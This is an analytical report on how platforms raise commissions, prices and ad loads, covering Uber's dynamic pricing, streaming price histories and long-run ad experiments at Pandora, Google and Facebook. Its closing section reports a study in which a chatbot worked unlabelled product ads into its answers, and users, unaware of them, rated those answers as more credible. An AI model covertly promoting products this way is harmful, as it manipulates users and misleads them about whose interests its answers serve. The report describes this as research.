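Lawsuits and regulators seem to have caused most of the cuts in app-store commissions. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in August 2020, when competition authorities in Europe and America were already investigating both. At the Apple trial in 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that the company's commission cut for small developers looked like a response to those pressures rather than to competition. Cook said it was mainly meant to help small businesses in the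 pandemic but admitted to having the lawsuits in mind. In Europe, a new law on large platforms led Apple to offer lower commissions from 2024, along with a new fee for each installation of popular apps. In 2025 the same judge barred Apple from taking any commission when American users followed a link to pay on a developer's own website. An appeals court later upheld the finding that Apple had defied an earlier order, but reopened the question of what it could charge.

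Competition did lower fees for computer games. Epic opened a store in December 2018 that kept only 12% of each sale. Days earlier Valve, which runs the largest store, Steam, had cut its share from 30% to as little as 20% for the best-selling games. Microsoft later matched Epic's 12%. People can install a computer game from any store they like, so a store with lower fees threatens the others. iPhone owners in most countries can't do that, which probably explains why it took courts to lower fees on phones.

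### Uber's path from subsidy to profit

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. To attract more passengers and drivers, it sold rides below cost, giving discounts to passengers and bonuses to drivers. Its commission does not reflect either.

On a ride with a standard fare of $10 and a 25% commission, the driver gets $7.50. If Uber gives the passenger $3 off and the driver a $2 bonus, it collects $7, pays out $9.50 and loses $2.50. If it then ends the discount and the bonus, the passenger pays 43% more, the driver earns 21% less and Uber makes $2.50. The commission stays at 25% throughout, so a list of commission increases would not include this change.

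Uber listed its shares in May 2019 and lost $8.6 billion on its operations that year. It made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023. Rakuten Intelligence, which analysed customers' receipts, found that the average price of an American ride with Uber or Lyft rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. A shortage of drivers during the pandemic caused some of the increase, and trips may also have become longer, so the end of subsidies doesn't explain all of it.

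Uber took 20% of fares when it started in London in the summer of 2012. From November 2015 it charged new drivers there 25%, while existing drivers stayed on the old rate. In February 2023 it replaced fixed commissions in London with what it calls dynamic pricing. Algorithms now set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the place, the time, the chance that either will cancel and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed, so Uber's share can differ on every trip.

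Drivers could no longer see what their passengers had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask. The best evidence on what happened next comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a group that represents gig workers, 258 British drivers used data-protection law to demand their trip records from Uber. The researchers matched fares to payments by their timestamps to calculate Uber's share of each trip.

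Uber's average share across trips stayed at 25%, which supports its claim that its cut had not changed. But its median share rose from 25% to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

An average across trips can hide a rise in Uber's share of total fares if Uber takes a bigger percentage of expensive trips, as Binns and colleagues found it did. Suppose Uber used to keep 25% of the fare on each of two trips, one for £10 and one for £30, or £10 in all. If it now keeps 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £30 fare, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it collects £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. The formula at the start of this section would show the increase because it divides total revenue by total fares, but Uber's statement about its average would not.

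The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. If these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, it accounts for more than half of the rise, since British consumer prices went up by about a fifth between the two periods. The earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, also includes the pandemic lockdowns.

Drivers' average hourly pay after inflation fell 14% in the year after the change, from £22.20 to £19.06, counting all the time they were logged in and available. If time spent waiting for a job is left out, as Uber prefers, it fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. So most of the loss came from longer waits, perhaps because more drivers had joined. All four figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

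Pay also became harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted the next year's pay. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. What drivers had learned about which trips paid well was then of little use. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers may have been able to learn the new system, though Uber could change it again.

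Passengers also paid more, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025). TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported that an Uber spokesperson did not recognise the figures. The spokesperson said that British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that drivers get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. The £1 billion doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer.

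The study's limits are a better reason for caution. It covers only 258 of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and they volunteered through a campaigning group. It also lacks records of the true fare from February 2022 to February 2023, the year just before dynamic pricing. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the new pricing's effect on pay from changes in demand and driver numbers. The uneven take rate is the firmest finding, because a fixed commission could not have produced it.

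### Lyft, and take rates that mislead

Lyft started in San Francisco in 2012 and raised its commission for new drivers from 20% to 25% in January 2016, within weeks of Uber's commission increase in London. Like Uber, it later began setting fares and driver pay separately. Lyft lost $2.7 billion on its operations in 2019 and made its first annual profit in 2024. Both companies charged more even though they compete for the same American passengers and drivers.

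In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers at least 70% of what passengers pay each week after "external fees", which include insurance, taxes and airport charges. On a $20 fare with $6 of external fees, the driver is guaranteed 70% of $14, or $9.80, which is 49% of what the passenger paid. Lyft may have no choice about most of the $6, so its take rate on this ride could reasonably be given as either 30% or 51%. A second study, reported by the Guardian in 2025, found that Uber's share rose from about 32% when it started setting fares and pay separately to over 42% by the end of 2024. That study used American data, and insurance takes a much larger part of fares in the US, so its 42% is not comparable with the British 29%.

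Estimates of Uber's share also depend on how discounts are counted. Suppose a £20 ride carries a £3 discount and the driver gets £14. Binns and colleagues use the full fare and put Uber's share at £6, or 30%. Uber deducts the discount from its share, which leaves £3, or 15% of the full fare.

Accounting changes can make it look as if a platform has raised its fees when it hasn't. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, with a right to the minimum wage. Uber responded in 2022 by having British passengers pay it directly instead of paying the driver. It had previously recorded only its commission as revenue, for example £5 on a £20 fare. It now recorded the whole £20 as revenue and the driver's £15 as a cost. On paper its take rate rose from 25% to 100%, although neither passengers nor drivers were paying more.

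This raises the worldwide figure. If Britain made up 8% of all fares and the take rate elsewhere stayed at 25%, the reported total would go from 25% to 31%. Uber's reported share of ride fares rose from roughly 20% in 2021 to nearly 29% in 2023, partly because of this change. The 2021 figure was also unusually low because Uber had subtracted $600 million from that year's revenue to settle British drivers' claims. According to TaxiPoint, Worker Info Exchange estimated that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025, based on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20% to 30%. If the group took those percentages from Uber's accounts, its estimate is probably much too high.

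Published rates and sets of individual payments are the safest evidence of when a fee rose, with company revenue as a last resort. On that basis, the two ride-hailing firms raised commissions about three and a half years after opening, sooner than any of the marketplaces is known to have done. This fits the prediction that services with a high cost per use will charge earlier, but six companies are too few to test it. eBay and Amazon may also have raised fees earlier than these sources record, so their dates are upper limits.

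| Platform | First rise found (years after opening) | Size | Later changes | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Marketplace | Between 2017 and 2022 (22 at most) | Total share from about 40% to over 50%; commission still 15% | New warehouse fees in 2024, none in 2025, further changes in January 2026 | Sellers, and shoppers where sellers raised prices |
| eBay | By 2002 (about 6 at most) | Up to 80% on some goods in 2005 | Up to 0.35 points in 2023 and again in 2025 | Sellers; buyers from private sellers in Britain since 2025 |
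| Etsy | July 2018 (13.1) | 3.5% to 5%, and now on shipping too | Compulsory ad fee for larger sellers in 2020; 6.5% in April 2022 | Sellers |
| Apple App Store | None in 18 years | – | Cut from 30% to 15% for small developers in January 2021 | – |
| Uber in London | November 2015 (3.4) | 20% to 25% for new drivers | Separate fares and pay from February 2023; median share 29% | Drivers, then passengers as well |
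| Lyft | January 2016 (about 3.5) | 20% to 25% for new drivers | Promise of 70% after external fees in February 2024 | Drivers |

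## Price rises and cuts to free use in subscription services

Etsy's sellers and Uber's drivers bore much of the cost when those companies raised their fees. Subscription services charge users directly. They can get more money from users by raising the price, removing something from the plan, or putting ads into a plan that people already pay for. Services with a free version can also cut it back so that more people pay.

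AI assistants resemble these subscription services more than Facebook. Most of their early consumer revenue came from monthly plans, and OpenAI had been selling one for three years when it tested its first ad. Spotify, like ChatGPT, has a large free version alongside the paid one. Netflix is a weaker match, because one more viewer costs it almost nothing, while every answer from an assistant uses computing power.

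### Four price histories

The waits in this table start on the day the paid plan went on sale in the United States, because a free service has no price to raise. The percentages apply to new American subscribers.

| Plan | On sale | First rise (years) | Later rises | First plan with ads | Limits on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, standard | Nov 2010, $7.99 | May 2014, 13% (3.5) | Oct 2015, 11%; Oct 2017, 10%; Jan 2019, 18%; Oct 2020, 8%; Jan 2022, 11%; Jan 2025, 16%; Mar 2026, 11% | Nov 2022 | One household, enforced from May 2023 |
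| Spotify, individual | Jul 2011, $9.99 | Jul 2023, 10% (12.0) | Jul 2024, 9%; Jan 2026, 8% | Free version had ads from the start | Address checks on family plans from 2019 |
| YouTube Premium, individual | Oct 2015, $9.99 | Jun 2018, 20% (2.6) | Jul 2023, 17%; Apr 2026, 14% | Mar 2025 | Household checks on family plans from 2025 |
| Amazon Prime, yearly, with video | Feb 2011, $79 | Mar 2014, 25% (3.1) | May 2018, 20%; Feb 2022, 17% | Jan 2024 | Two adults per household from 2015 |

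Netflix's first price rise has several possible dates. The company introduced streaming in 2007 as a free extra for people who rented its DVDs by post, and began selling it separately in November 2010. In July 2011 it split the two services, which raised the price of having both by 60%, from $9.99 to about $16. Streaming alone still cost $7.99, so the table omits this rise. Persaud (2026), in *Here's How Much A Netflix Subscription Cost In 2016 Vs. 2026*, dates the move from $7.99 to $9.99 to 2016, but new subscribers had been paying more than $7.99 since May 2014. In 2016 Netflix stopped honouring the old price for existing subscribers.

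The 2011 split drove away Netflix customers, and its American total fell from 24.6 million to 23.8 million in three months, about 3%. HuffPost (2011) quotes the company telling investors that long-term members "felt shocked by the pricing changes". Price was not the only cause. Netflix had also angered people with a plan, later dropped, to rename its DVD service Qwikster, and the pay channel Starz had said it would stop supplying films, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Netflix loses more U.S. subscribers than predicted*.

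In January 2022 Netflix raised its standard plan from $13.99 to $15.49, and that quarter it lost 640,000 subscribers in the US and Canada (informitv, 2022), just under 1% of its subscribers there. With an 11% higher price, it could have lost almost 10% before its revenue fell. Netflix also lost 200,000 subscribers worldwide, its first global loss in a decade, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the price rise. The company estimated that leaving Russia reduced its total by 700,000 (letter quoted by Cartt.ca, 2022), so it would otherwise have gained 500,000. Growth returned in the third quarter (Fortune, 2022), before the cheaper plan with ads went on sale.

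Outsiders know less about the two latest rises because Netflix stopped reporting quarterly subscriber numbers at the end of 2024 (Fortune (2025)). Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 325 million paid memberships, up from about 302 million a year earlier, so the service kept growing after the January 2025 rise. Its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports only that the results of the 2026 rises matched those of earlier ones. Netflix later said that cancellations had improved from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026).

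Spotify kept its American price at $9.99 for twelve years. Shukla (2026), in *How Much Did A Spotify Subscription Cost In 2016 Vs. 2026?*, calculates that $9.99 in July 2011 is worth $14.90 today, so even at $12.99 the individual plan is about 13% cheaper after inflation than it was in 2011. Netflix's standard plan costs 41% more than in 2016 after inflation, though Netflix also has far more of its own shows and films than it did then.

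Spotify had 220 million paying subscribers just before its 2023 price rise and 306 million by late 2026. The rises didn't cause a worldwide exodus, but much of the growth may have come from countries with lower prices, and Spotify could still have lost subscribers in America.

YouTube's figures are harder to interpret. Its paid music and video plans grew from 80 million subscribers in late 2022 to 125 million by March 2025, including free trials, despite the 2023 price rise. But YouTube also began blocking people who used ad blockers in 2023, so some new subscribers may have joined to escape a worse free version, and the figures don't distinguish them from satisfied customers. Ars Technica's *YouTube increases Premium price again, says 90-second unskippable ads are a bug* (2026) reported that when the price rose again in April 2026, people who didn't pay were also seeing longer ad breaks,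 some of which YouTube blamed on a bug.

Most price rises take effect unless the subscriber cancels, so some people pay because they didn't read the email. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ignore YouTube's price rise email and you lose Premium* that YouTube's notice in Europe in August 2026 required subscribers to accept the new price or lose the service. If YouTube published the number who failed to accept, it would be unusually good evidence of how much a subscription business depends on habit.

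### A new plan with ads, and ads in the old plan

In November 2022 Netflix started selling a plan with ads for $6.99 a month. Subscribers on the $15.49 standard plan kept it without ads, so the launch left no one worse off, and it benefited anyone willing to watch ads to save $8.50 a month.

In January 2024, Amazon put ads into Prime Video for members who had already paid for a service without them, and charged $2.99 a month to remove them (Fortune, 2023). That fee is a rough upper limit on each member's monthly loss, because paying it removed the ads. It adds up to $36 a year, or 26% on top of a $139 membership. Members who minded the ads less lost less, but none gained unless the money paid for better programmes. Amazon doesn't publish figures showing how many members left, and Prime's free delivery gave them another reason to stay. Tech Times' *Amazon Music Will Reportedly Get Ads, Remove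 Downloads For Select Prime Members* (2026) suggests that Amazon is doing the same with music.

Disney+ is harder to classify. The Desk (2026) groups it with Netflix, as a service that offered a cheaper plan with ads. Shafer (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, groups it with Prime Video, because subscribers had to pay more to keep watching without ads. Shafer's grouping fits the prices better. Disney+ without ads cost $7.99 a month until December 2022, when its price rose 38% to $10.99 and the plan with ads was introduced at $7.99.

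Netflix later moved some way towards Amazon's approach. In July 2023 it stopped selling its $9.99 Basic plan, which had no ads, to new American subscribers. The cheapest plan without ads then cost $15.49, and by March 2026 it cost $19.99, so the lowest price for Netflix without ads doubled in under three years. The Information interpreted an October 2023 rise in the price of the premium plan as a way of pushing people towards the plan with ads.

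A cheap plan with ads makes it safer to raise the other prices, because subscribers who object can move down instead of leaving. Shafer gives this explanation for why the average American price of ad-free plans rose 7.7% a year from 2020 to 2026, while the cheapest plan each service offers rose 4.6% a year. Over six years, those rates compound to about 56% and 31%. In Ji and colleagues' model of assistant pricing, people on the ad-free plan also pay more once the company has a plan with ads. Prices might have risen without the cheap plans, but someone who judged Netflix's 2022 plan with ads by its first day would have missed most of its likely effect.

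### Ad load since then

Amazon said at first that it aimed to show meaningfully fewer ads on Prime Video than its rivals did, reportedly 2 to 3.5 minutes an hour. By June 2025 the figure was 4 to 6 minutes, according to documents and six ad buyers cited in *Amazon Doubles Prime Video Ads to 6 Minutes Per Hour* (Stenberg, 2025). Ampere Analysis, a media research firm, found that the volume of ads rose by just over 50% between April and June 2025 and put Netflix's ad load at about a third of Amazon's (*Prime Video US increases ad load*, Advanced Television, 2025).

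Ampere's newer figures, in Oberoi (2026), *No, you're not imagining it*, don't fit with this. Prime Video showed 2.78 minutes of ads an hour in January 2026 and 2.60 in August. Netflix's January figure of 1.40 is still about a third of the earlier range for Amazon, so either Amazon cut its ads heavily in late 2025 or Ampere now counts Prime Video's ads differently. Netflix's ad load rose 74% in seven months, to 2.44 minutes, and the average across the major American services rose 18%.

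Google's and Facebook's most disputed increases in advertising came about a decade after their first ads. Amazon doubled Prime Video's ad load within a year and a half, if Stenberg's range is right, and Netflix's ad load jumped in the company's fourth year of selling ads. Even after the jump, Netflix shows far fewer ads than Paramount+, which shows 9.01 minutes an hour.

### Limits on sharing

In 2022 Netflix estimated that more than 100 million households were watching on somebody else's account. The company had tolerated this free use for years. In May 2023, more than 16 years after it started streaming, it began enforcing its one-household rule in the US and charging $7.99 a month for each extra person.

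Netflix grew from about 232 million subscribers in March 2023 to 260 million at the end of the year, a 12% rise. Enforcement against password sharing probably caused a good part of this, but people who lost a borrowed account could also take the new $6.99 plan, and fewer might have signed up without it. By October 2024 most analysts thought the boost was temporary, according to Shaw (2024), though Netflix still added more than 5 million customers that quarter. The subscriber totals don't show how many households stopped watching instead of signing up.

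### Cuts to free storage and features

Google Photos opened in May 2015 with unlimited free storage for slightly compressed pictures. From June 2021, new uploads counted towards each Google account's free 15 gigabytes, which also covered email and files, but pictures already uploaded did not. Google estimated that more than 80% of users had room for about three more years of photos, so most of them would not have noticed the change until about 2024. By then, leaving meant moving nine years of pictures, while 100 gigabytes of storage cost $1.99 a month. Google's paid storage service passed 100 million subscribers in February 2024, but it also sold other features, so the total doesn't show how many people paid because of the limit.

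Spotify cut its free version much sooner. In May 2011, 2.6 years after its launch, it limited free listeners in Europe to ten hours a month and five plays of each song. Its paying subscribers doubled from one million in March to two million in September, but it also opened in America in July. Spotify had dropped both limits by early 2014, so a cut to free use isn't always permanent.

Dropbox limited free accounts to three devices in March 2019, 10.5 years after it opened. It gained 1.6 million paying users that year, slightly fewer than the 1.7 million in 2018. The limit doesn't seem to have brought in many more paying users than usual, although Dropbox also raised the price of its main personal plan in 2019, which may have put some people off. Evernote, a note-taking app, limited free accounts to two devices 8 years after it opened, and Microsoft's online storage service cut its free allowance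 from 25 gigabytes to 7 gigabytes after 4.7 years.

The median wait for these five services is six years. They were chosen because they made well-known cuts, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a cut is. Gmail, by contrast, has raised its free storage from one gigabyte at its 2004 launch to 15.

### Years to the first rise, and between rises

Adding three more subscription services to the four in the table gives a better idea of the usual wait for a first price rise. Disney+ raised its price after 1.4 years, and Peacock, an American video service, after 3.0. Apple Music took 7.3 years and has raised its price only twice in 11 years, according to Mixmag's *Apple Music hikes subscription fees following “rising licence costs”* (2026). The median for the seven is 3.1 years, the same as the median wait for a first ad on free services. Waits range from 1.4 years for Disney+ to 12 for Spotify.

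The two slowest are both music services. Spotify and Apple Music sell nearly the same songs, so a subscriber who leaves one loses playlists but little music, whereas a Netflix subscriber who leaves loses Netflix's own shows. This fits the prediction that services with close rivals delay charging, but there are only two cases, and the explanation was proposed after the data were known.

Later rises come faster, with a median of 1.4 years between one rise and the next across 21 gaps at the seven services. Netflix accounts for seven of those gaps, but the median of the seven services' individual medians is also 1.4 years. The figure is probably a little low because it leaves out the unfinished waits since each service's latest rise.

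The pace of price rises also changed around 2022. Shafer found that most American video services held their prices through the pandemic and began regular rises in 2023 and 2024. Peacock has raised its prices four times in four years (Rusak, 2026, *Every Streaming Cost Increase In 2026*). By then, subscriber growth had slowed and interest rates had gone up. Either change should make a company charge sooner, so these histories can't show which mattered more.

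The median rise among the four plans in the table was 13%. Ampere found that the average rise at Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon fell from 24% of the old price in 2023–24 to 14% in 2025–26, and suggested that services may be nearing the limit of what people will pay (NewscastStudio's *Streaming price hikes shrink as ad-supported tiers gain importance* (2026)). But the average rise in dollars only fell from $1.67 to $1.54, so the percentage fell mostly because the old prices were much higher in 2025–26.

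## How users respond when a service gets worse

Netflix, Spotify and YouTube all gained subscribers after raising their prices, but those totals can't show how many more they would have gained at the old price. Randomised experiments can measure that kind of effect, and several companies have run them on advertising.

An ad-funded platform gains from each extra ad until people use the service so much less that the lost ad views cost more than the extra ad earns. The speed of this response also matters, because if people take a year to drift away, a company that tests an extra ad for two weeks will see nearly all of the revenue and only a little of the loss.

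### Pandora's 21-month experiment

The most detailed public test comes from Pandora, an American music service that works like a personalised radio station. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pandora varied how much advertising almost 35 million listeners heard from June 2014 to April 2016. One of the paper's four authors works for Pandora's owner.

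Pandora normally interrupted the music four times an hour, alternating between one ad and two per break. The experiment combined three, four or six breaks an hour with one ad, two ads or the usual alternation, making nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners each. Another 18 million stayed on the normal schedule as a control group. Each listener kept the same schedule throughout, and Pandora assigned new listeners to groups at random.

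In Pandora's experiment, the heaviest schedule allowed 12 ads an hour, but people on it heard only 5.0 on average because Pandora hadn't always sold enough ads to fill the slots and the experiment covered only its phone and tablet apps. The control group heard 3.6 ads an hour and the lightest group 2.7. By the last month, the heaviest group was listening 4.5% less than the lightest. Each extra ad per hour, an increase of about 28% on the control group's load, cut listening by 2.08%. Across the nine groups, listening fell almost linearly as ad load rose, with no sign of a sudden drop up to five ads an hour.

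About 42% of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days, 40% from people who had stopped using it in the final month, and only about 18% from people listening for less time on the days they used it. An extra ad makes people a little less likely to open the app the next day, but it doesn't seem to make many of them switch off while they are listening.

Each extra ad per hour also raised the share of listeners paying $4.99 a month for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points. People aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

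At first, 10% more ads cut listening by about 0.2%. The loss grew to 0.7% by the end, taking 12 to 15 months to level off. A test lasting a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three.

Goli and colleagues also estimated the effect from the control group's ordinary records, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. These estimates overstated the loss of listening by 1.7 to 5.5 times and wrongly suggested that more ads reduce subscriptions. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so people who listen all day run out of ads. Their heavy listening lowered their ad load, which made ads appear to reduce listening more than they did.

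### What a one-month test would miss

Pandora's agreement with the researchers kept its ad revenue out of the paper, so a break-even calculation needs an assumed price per ad. Suppose each ad earns 2 cents and listeners hear 3.6 ads an hour over a million hours a month. The company would earn $72,000 a month, and one more ad an hour would add $20,000 if nobody listened less.

The early estimates imply that the extra ad would cut listening by about 0.55% after one month, and the measured loss after 21 months was 2.08%. The table's second revenue row assumes that the company has already sold most of the ads that advertisers want, so playing more ads lowers the price of all of them, and the extra ad adds only $1,000 per million hours.

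| | Before | After 1 month | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours listened | 1,000,000 | 994,500 | 979,200 |
| Revenue if the extra ad sells for 2 cents | $72,000 | $91,500 | $90,100 |
| Revenue if the extra ad adds only $1,000 | $72,000 | $72,600 | $71,500 |

If the ad sells at the full price, the length of the test hardly matters. Listening would have to fall by almost 22% to cancel the gain, about ten times the fall Pandora measured. If the ad adds only $1,000, a one-month test shows a profit of $600, and the company keeps an ad that eventually loses $500 a month.

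That reversal happens only if the extra ad raises revenue per hour by between about 0.55% and 2.1%. This range is narrow, but a company ends up in it if it keeps adding ads for as long as its tests show a profit. Short tests therefore lead a company to run a few ads too many, but it has so many in the first place because listeners put up with most of them.

Subscription revenue could also change the result. If the million hours came from 100,000 listeners, another 145 of them would pay $4.99 a month, or about $720 a month in total. That would roughly cover the $500 loss and the ad revenue lost from those new subscribers.

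Subscriptions also respond faster to changes in ad load than listening does. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in under six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that checks its results after six months would see the whole gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

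The follow-up also tested setting a separate ad load for each Pandora listener. Playing more ads to the people most likely to subscribe, and fewer to others, would raise subscription profits by 7% without lowering ad profits. It would leave listeners about 2% worse off on average, with larger losses for those willing to pay the most. To get the same number of subscribers with one ad load for everyone, Pandora would have to play more than 22% more ads. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snap, which owns Snapchat, withholds some kinds of ad from some users at random to estimate how much the ads reduce each person's use. If platforms can direct ads to the people who will tolerate them, the risk of losing other users does less to limit how many ads they show.

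### Users who learn to ignore ads

People can also respond to ads by clicking on fewer of them, which costs the company money even if nobody leaves. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google's search ads team measured this. They call it "ads blindness" when people become less likely to click on ads and "sightedness" when they become more likely to.

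Suppose a results page shows two ads and people click each one 5% of the time, which makes 10 clicks per 100 searches. Google adds a third ad, and a two-week test shows a large gain, to 15 clicks. But if the extra ads are poor and people gradually become 40% less likely to click on any ad, the three ads eventually get only 9 clicks.

The Google team found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove this learning, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the 2015 paper on this work, reports that Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by 50%. This is the clearest case of users' behaviour making a large platform retreat, but the retreat was limited. The following year, Google made room for a fourth text ad above its desktop results.

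Experiments as long as these are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. On social media, the effect of a change in ranking on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up along a smooth curve, a two-week test would measure a little over a quarter of the final effect.

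The specialists mostly agreed that a short test gets the direction of an effect right even when it gets the size wrong. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But two months is early by Pandora's standard, so the Netflix figure is weak evidence about effects that take a year. The specialists also listed exceptions, including very aggressive charging in games and changes to the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and ad-heavy pages for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

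### How much Facebook users mind ads

People can dislike Facebook's ads and still use it every day, so time spent on it is a poor measure of how much the ads annoy them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) measured what Facebook was worth to people by offering them money to give it up.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In spring 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month. They later paid a random few of those who accepted and stayed off Facebook, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

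Half of the people without ads would have given up Facebook for $31.95 or less, compared with $31.04 for those with ads. That 91-cent gap could be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a gap as large as $3.18. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that ads reduce Facebook's value to the median user by no more than 10%.

A loss just under that limit would still matter, since Amazon charges about as much to remove the ads from Prime Video. The study rules out a large harm to the typical user, but not a smaller one that people would pay to avoid.

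Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, a fifth used to, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. That matters less than it would in an opinion survey, because users' account numbers determined who saw ads. A bigger concern is that the researchers could invite only people who had used Facebook in the past month, which excluded anyone the ads had already driven away. People in the ad-free group were also more likely to complete the survey (3.1% against 2.4%). If the users most irritated by ads ignored the survey, the figure for the group with ads is too high.

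The holdout wasn't perfect either, since its members still saw a few ads outside the news feed and their friends saw ads as usual. If ads make people post less, everyone's feed gets duller, including the feeds of people who see no ads, and comparing the two groups misses that loss. The $31 doesn't show that users are content, because people who give up Facebook will probably turn to another app that also carries ads, which makes Facebook look better by comparison in both groups.

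Researchers without Meta's help found much the same. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks, and the effect had not grown after 19 weeks. They valued Facebook no more than the control group did, but the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. The extension also worked only on computers.

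For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but in the long run these people spent 13% less time on Facebook. This supports Judge Boasberg's view, in the Meta case, that the harm from an ad depends on how well it suits the person, and it also suggests that poorly matched ads can drive people away faster than additional ads.

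The three experiments found similar effects on time spent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that in the holdout study, 10% more ads reduced time on Facebook by about 0.9%. Their own result and Pandora's both work out to a drop of about 0.7%. At those rates, tripling the ad load, as Facebook did in its mobile feed between 2014 and 2022, would reduce the time people spend there by roughly 7% to 10%. Most companies would accept that loss to show three times as many ads, even if ad prices fell somewhat.

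### Searching more and finding less

Usage is hard to interpret for search engines, because a person who can't find something may use the service more. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, tested this in an Android app store that has over 70% of the market in an Asian country. For 66 days from September 2023, the store showed more than five million users between one and six ads above their search results. A typical phone screen fits about eight results, so six ads left room for about two unpaid ones.

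| Ads above the results | Revenue per user (scaled) | Apps installed per user | Share of users searching on a given day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.72 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 41.61 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 44.54 | 3.13 | 4.89% | 5.30 |
| 4 | 46.39 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 5 | 49.47 | 3.06 | 4.85% | 5.28 |
| 6 | 51.18 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

Going from one ad to six raised revenue by 43%. Daily use fell by 2.2% and installs by 5%, while searches per user rose by 3.3%. Installs per search fell by about 8%, so the increase in searches doesn't show that people liked the new page. The app they wanted was probably further down, so they searched again.

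More searching can also be a good sign. In an experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2024), cited by Goli and colleagues, people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads gave them useful information. The number of searches alone can't show whether a service has become more useful or worse, so the app store's figures for installs are especially valuable. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often, according to research that Sigerson and colleagues describe.

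The app store's losses would probably have grown after the experiment ended. Use was gradually falling among people who saw four or more ads, and the experiment lasted only 66 days, about a tenth as long as Pandora's.

On the searches where ads converted worst, extra ads brought in no more revenue and sometimes reduced it, because they distracted people from the one ad that might have worked. The store then tried an algorithm that chose the number of ads for each search. It brought in about as much revenue as showing five ads every time, with about 3% more installs. A company that makes money from search therefore has some reason to keep ads off the searches where they are useless, even if its users never complain.

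### Ads inside chatbot answers

People can't use a service less because of ads they don't notice. On a results page, an ad is at least a separate item, but a chatbot can work a recommendation into its answer. Two groups of researchers have tested this on people who didn't know the chatbot might favour some products.

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and could mention products suited to the user's interests. They gave each of 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. About half of the people with labelled ads didn't notice any ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. They rated the labelled version as less trustworthy and more intrusive, and once participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative. Each group had only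 about 60 people, so the exact percentages are imprecise.

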